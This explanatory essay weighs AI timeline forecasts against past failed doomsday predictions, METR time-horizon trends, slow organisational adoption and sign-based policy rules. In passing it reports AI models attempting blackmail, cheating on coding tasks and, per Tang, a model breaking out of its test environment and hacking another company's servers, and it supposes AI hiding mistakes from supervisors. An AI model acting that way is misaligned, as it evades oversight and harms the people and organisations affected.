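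Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake comes in the second stage, when people move from "this is possible" to "this will happen soon". In his view, AI forecasters make the same leap and then support it with elaborate models whose inputs are guesses. He pointed out that Cotra based her 2020 model on a route to transformative AI that she had called relatively unrealistic but used because it was simpler to analyse.

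This warning is useful because it gives readers a particular step to check. It also needs less historical evidence than the claim that doomsdays never come. Landau-Taylor accepted that technology might one day destroy civilisation and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argued that people naturally feel they live at the most important moment in history, and that each generation of prophets thinks it is smarter than the earlier ones that were wrong. He compared AI with the Human Genome Project, which many experts had expected to transform human life and which he considered a notorious disappointment.

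He also wrote that the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. That bet nearly always wins, but someone who predicted each year that the Soviet Union would survive would also have been right 22 times out of 23. A psychological bias can explain why people want to believe a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. deBoer's assessment of AI has not held up well. He thought language models' abilities were mostly tricks, but in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

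Some items on the list of failed doomsdays are not clear failures either. Nuclear winter was a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, and no such war has happened. Pollution fell partly because most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s, so some of the warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted.

Other warnings were partly right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Civilisation survived, but the war came within seven years, aircraft destroyed whole city centres, and about 7% of Europe's population died. The blogger algon33 made a similar point about warnings that people now laugh at. Critics of coffee houses said they would breed rebellion, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Many textile workers lost their jobs to mechanical looms, as critics had warned.

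### Choosing which examples to count

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has replied to people who compare fears of AI with old fears of coffee. He argued that a single false alarm shows only that false alarms sometimes happen, which everyone already knew. The other side can list dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions before the First World War.

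Alexander admitted that people worried about AI make the same mistake. They often mention that Rutherford dismissed atomic power just before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This shows that an expert can wrongly dismiss a technology, but not that today's sceptics are doing so. A list of failed predictions or of wrong dismissals would be evidence only if we knew which kind of mistake is more common, and nobody has made a fair count.

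Even a fair count would provide only a base rate. Suppose that 1 in 100 dated predictions of a great upheaval came true. The odds that a new one is right would start at 1 to 99, and then the forecaster's evidence would change them:

new odds = starting odds × (how likely the evidence is if the forecast is right ÷ how likely it is if the forecast is wrong)

If a forecast starts with a 1% chance of being right, and the evidence is 50 times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong, the odds become 50 to 99, which is a chance of about 34%. The chance stays at 1% if the evidence is equally likely either way.

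Miller based his prediction on the Book of Daniel, which would have read the same whether or not the world was going to end in 1844. Rapid growth in what AI can do, by contrast, is more likely if AI will soon be able to replace AI researchers than if that is fifty years away. People disagree about how much more likely, and a list of failed prophecies can't settle that.

A forecast that AI will be able to do a certain job by 2028 belongs in the reference class of technology forecasts, and in collections of such forecasts, those about computing did better than most. The forecast that AI will then kill everyone is a separate claim with its own evidence. Failed doomsday predictions are more relevant to that claim than to forecasts of when AI will reach some level of skill.

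### Nobody could look back on a correct forecast of extinction

Another problem with the record of extinction forecasts is that nobody would be alive to count one that came true. Anyone looking at the record would therefore find no successes, however dangerous the past had been.

Philosophers disagree about whether our survival so far is evidence about the risk. Even if it is, it is fairly weak evidence. Suppose that nuclear weapons had a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. People would still have had a 45% chance of surviving the first eighty years (0.99⁸⁰). With a yearly risk of 0.1%, they would have had a 92% chance. Survival is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, even though that risk is ten times smaller.

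This reply applies only to forecasts of complete extinction. Plagues, famines and wars leave survivors who can check the predictions. Anyone can also check whether AI reached a given level by a given date, so the failed AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s keep their full weight as evidence.

The reply that nobody would be around to record a correct doomsday also doesn't make a forecast more believable. Harold Camping could truthfully have said it, but he still had no good reason to choose 21 May 2011. People have to judge a forecast by the argument for it when there could be no record of its success.

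### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid giving a date for the arrival of AI smarter than people. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they say it is an easy call that such AI will kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods, but that its timing is a hard call, which they don't claim to be able to make.

It can be reasonable to be sure of an event and unsure of its date. Astronomers are confident that T Coronae Borealis will erupt again, though they keep getting the year wrong. But a prediction without a date still needs evidence. The astronomers' confidence comes from past eruptions and from knowing roughly how the explosion works. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a theory of what training does to an AI's motives.

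Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this theory is untestable. They accepted that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but argued that a good theory should also predict something about today's AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases that they thought fit their theory, such as models that tried blackmail or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues replied that this is very human behaviour, so it doesn't show that AI has alien motives. They also noted that most AI models are friendly most of the time.

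Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to this last point was that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendliness is weak evidence of their real motives. Barnett and colleagues objected that one could say the same of someone who brings biscuits to work, since poisoners can be generous too. The comparison is not quite fair, because people know much more about human motives than about those of AI. But Barnett and colleagues are right that friendly behaviour does not support a theory that would also have fitted hostile behaviour.

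The complaint that a theory is untestable also applies to the optimists. Suppose one person thinks AI will stay friendly as it becomes more powerful, and another thinks it will seem friendly until it can take over. If both expect the same behaviour before then, nothing they observe until that point can favour either view.

An undated claim can also be testable in some ways and not in others. "AI will overtake people some day" could come true, but no number of uneventful years would prove it false. The same goes for Babson's warning of a crash "sooner or later". Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about extinction is easier to prove wrong because it has a condition. It would be false if someone built superintelligence by current methods and people went on living normally, but that test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it.

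Undated forecasts become more useful when forecasters give a yearly chance. Suppose one forecaster says that an event has a 5% chance each year and another says 1%. The first rate implies a 36% chance that twenty years will pass without the event, and the second implies 82%, so a wait that long favours the second forecaster by a little over two to one. Forecasters can also predict what will happen at an earlier stage, for example that when AI can do a week's work unaided, it will hide its mistakes from its supervisors more often than current models do. People could check that prediction even if no one had named a year.

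### Measured trends over a short lead time

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people can rarely predict the timing of a major technical development more than a year or two ahead. Even the inventors often can't. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he led the first one. Outsiders know even less, because the date depends on what the best-informed people have worked out, not on what a typical expert knows.

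Yudkowsky also described a way to test whether experts have a real model of progress. At a conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, where the best recent result was between 50 and 60%. A few months later, a new system reached about 70%. The forecast had not failed, but it already looked much less safe. The story comes from one side of the argument, but the question is a good one for anyone sure of a distant date.

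People who trust measured trends try to stay within this short range. They can point to a good recent record, since those who expected the faster trend of 2024 to continue did better than most. METR's latest measurements, from Kinniment and colleagues, also make it possible to see how quickly such forecasts become uncertain:

| Lead time from November 2026 | Time horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months | Ratio |
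|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 27 hours | 1 |
| 1 year | About 270 hours | About 90 hours | 3 |
| 3 years | About 28,000 hours | About 950 hours | 29 |

Under both forecasts, AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a couple of weeks or more after one year. After three years, the task length is about half a working year under one forecast and fourteen years under the other. A short extrapolation can therefore be useful even if the forecaster is unsure of the growth rate.

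However, this predicts a test score, and most people want to know about an event, such as AI replacing researchers. Nobody knows what score that would take, or how far progress on work a computer can check carries over to work that is harder to judge.

A short lead time also doesn't make a poor method reliable. Camping was still certain on the day before his deadline, and economists have missed recessions that had already begun. The November forecast for 2027 covers a period only 2 to 14 months away, and it uses far better data than Camping had. But less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues' model had failed to predict AI's effect on research.

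Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that simply extending the trend in METR's October assessment could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He listed ways this could fail to happen: governments could stop the companies, the companies could stop themselves, METR's estimates could be wrong, progress could hit a bottleneck, or automated research could matter less than people expect. He reported that METR had seen no bottleneck or strong slowdown in returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence against a bottleneck, but METR looked at only one company, and bottlenecks may become visible only once progress reaches them.

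### When AI can do something and when society changes

Some researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly but its effects to take much longer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They still called AI a transformative technology.

Kapoor and colleagues used medicine as an example. AI may soon find promising drugs much faster, but each drug still needs clinical trials, which take years. They thought many people either assume superintelligence will remove this obstacle or treat it as permanent. They wanted to ask instead whether regulators could safely make trials faster, for instance by doing more testing on computers. On this view, the date when AI cures a disease depends partly on decisions about trials.

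The history of earlier software supports them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* found that in many fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations were using methods decades behind the latest research. One reason is that complicated models are hard to test for every situation they will face. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

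Companies are having similar trouble with current AI. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reported that businesses were spending billions of dollars on AI tools and that most had not worked out what to do next. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, heard from executives that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive. These teams were causing arguments with other departments, whose procedures had not changed, and were not making the whole company faster. Mollick's evidence consists of executives' impressions, and a team's output is hard to measure, but it agrees with Peck's account.

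This position can be right even if AI becomes able to do research in 2027. Suppose AI becomes capable of most office work in 2028 and organisations take between 5 and 20 years to reorganise around it. The large economic effects would then come between 2033 and 2048. Someone who predicts 2028 and someone who predicts 2040 might agree about AI but be predicting different events. Transformative AI means AI that changes society, so the later date is the relevant one.

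Slow adoption gives less protection against dangers that don't depend on it. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or banks, and it has strong reasons to do so quickly. A model can also be dangerous before any organisation adopts it. Tang described an incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke out of its test environment and hacked into another AI company's servers.

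Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI can't yet do open-ended research well. In their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. This is direct evidence about the ability that matters for runaway progress, but it comes from very few papers and could soon be out of date. The researchers plan to repeat the test often with newer models, partly to get early warning if they are wrong.

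### Doubt makes the range wider in both directions

People often treat doubt about an early date as a reason to expect a late one. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an AI milestone is four years away, with an 80% chance that the wait will be between two and eight years. A critic persuades them that their method is unreliable, without showing that it errs in either direction. They keep four years as the median and double the margins, so that the 80% range runs from one year to sixteen. If the uncertainty has the usual bell shape on a scale where each doubling of the wait is one step, the chances become:

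| Length of the wait | Before the criticism | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.5% | 10% |
| Less than 2 years | 10% | 26% |
| Less than 4 years | 50% | 50% |
| More than 8 years | 10% | 26% |
| More than 16 years | 0.5% | 10% |

The critic's argument makes a very early date much more likely, as well as a very late one. The average wait rises from 4.6 years to 7.2, because a wait can be decades longer than expected but can't be less than zero. But someone who cares about being ready in time should be more worried than before about the next two years.

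Doubt about an assumption behind an early date is a reason to expect a later one. The forecast for 2027 requires that progress on tests continues, that it carries over to real research and that nobody slows it down. If the chances of these are 80%, 60% and 75%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of all three is 36%. The milestone would be delayed if any one of them failed. Doubt can also be a reason to expect an earlier date, if it concerns an assumption behind a late one. Cotra's median of 2050 relied on slow progress in algorithms, and once that assumption failed, her method gave a date much closer to 2030.

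It also matters what people would believe instead. A forecaster might give equal weight to a model that puts the chance of 2027 at 60% and a survey that puts it at 2%, for an overall chance of 31%. If they lose faith in the model, their estimate will move towards the survey's, and so towards a later date. That shift relies on the survey, so they should ask whether it deserves their trust.

In a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two AI conferences in 2015, some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave even odds of it happening within 44 years. Others were asked about every occupation instead, and they gave even odds within 121 years. This small change in wording moved the date by 77 years, which suggests that many of the researchers had no firm view of when it would happen, and the later figure is no safer to rely on than the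 earlier one.

Recent forecasts have often been too late. If Anyone Builds It cites Metaculus, where the forecast date for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Mollick gives a more extreme example, in which the Riemann hypothesis was proved a few weeks after betting markets had forecast a proof in 2035 and one leading mathematician had expected none before 2050.

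These are examples too, and a sceptic could reply with Elon Musk's repeated predictions of AI within a year. Several large moves in the same direction on Metaculus also suggest that forecasters there were reacting too slowly to new evidence, as economists sometimes do. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, so they don't show the same pattern.

### Deciding without a date

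If Anyone Builds It argues that people may not know when superintelligence is coming until it is too late, and so have to act while uncertain. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which governments would start planning at once if astronomers saw an alien spacecraft due to land in thirty years.

Knowing the date makes the decision easier in that example, but many decisions need only a rough idea of the chance. Suppose a preparation costs 1 unit a year and would prevent 100 units of harm if powerful AI arrived that year. It is worthwhile if the yearly chance is above 1%, so a forecaster who says 3% and one who says 50% should both support it. Dates matter most for expensive choices, such as a pause that costs 20 units a year and prevents the same harm. The pause is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is above 20%, so the two forecasters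 will disagree about it.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several preparations that could start early. Governments could remove rules that needlessly make it hard for officials to use advanced AI tools. Researchers could build AI that helps people negotiate and make decisions, and lawyers could begin work on institutions for new problems, such as what rights digital minds should have. Better tools and less bureaucracy would be useful even if powerful AI took another thirty years. Early work on laws for digital minds is riskier, because nobody yet knows what those minds would be like.

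Other plans can depend on an observable sign. A government might decide now to restrict AI research once outside inspectors find that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading company. Nobody has to know when that will happen. Amodei's proposed speed limit also depends on what AI is doing rather than on the year.

It helps to agree beforehand on which sign would call for action. Yudkowsky drew a comparison with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. People reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. He thought people would always be able to explain away evidence about AI, as they could the smoke, and that no alarm would ever make it socially acceptable to react. A rule agreed in advance could serve as that alarm, though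 companies might still argue over whether they had met its conditions.

The sign also has to come early enough. If a new law takes 18 months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that time, a 32-fold increase. A government that wanted rules in place before AI could do a working year's task, about 2,000 hours, would have to start when the horizon reached about 62 hours. METR has already measured a horizon of 27 hours. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, the government could wait until they reached about 340 hours, so even this plan depends on a forecast of how fast they will grow.

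Someone also has to be able to see the sign, and outsiders have little information about research inside AI companies. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's October assessment to protect information that could help other AI developers. According to Tang, Amodei committed in September to keeping outside evaluators on site permanently, and Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI. These evaluators could report that a company had passed an agreed threshold without publishing its secrets.

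These plans have drawbacks even if powerful AI is far off. In the earlier example, thirty years of the cheap preparation would cost 30 units, and pausing for as long would cost 600. Slower progress could also delay medical treatments. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A sign-based rule avoids most of these losses until the sign appears, but a badly chosen sign could stop useful work for no reason.

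Plans that depend on a near date have a different drawback. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence in perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows it down. He advised most non-technical people in AI safety to drop plans that were unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and to lobby AI companies or California's government for a pause or a much slower pace. He recommended lobbying the federal government only if a major incident, about ten times as serious as one that had already happened, occurred within the next six months, so that part of his plan depends on a warning sign as well as a date.

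If superintelligence arrives in 2028, slower projects will finish too late to help. But if it is twenty years away, people who followed the advice to drop those projects would have given up training, research and institution-building that could have been ready in time. The Catholic Apostolic Church made a similar mistake when it expected Christ to return soon and made no lasting arrangements for appointing clergy. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion power, saw a familiar pattern in promises that utopia was only one more round of investment away. Keeping some people on slower work would do little harm if superintelligence arrived in 2028, and would matter a great deal if it didn't.
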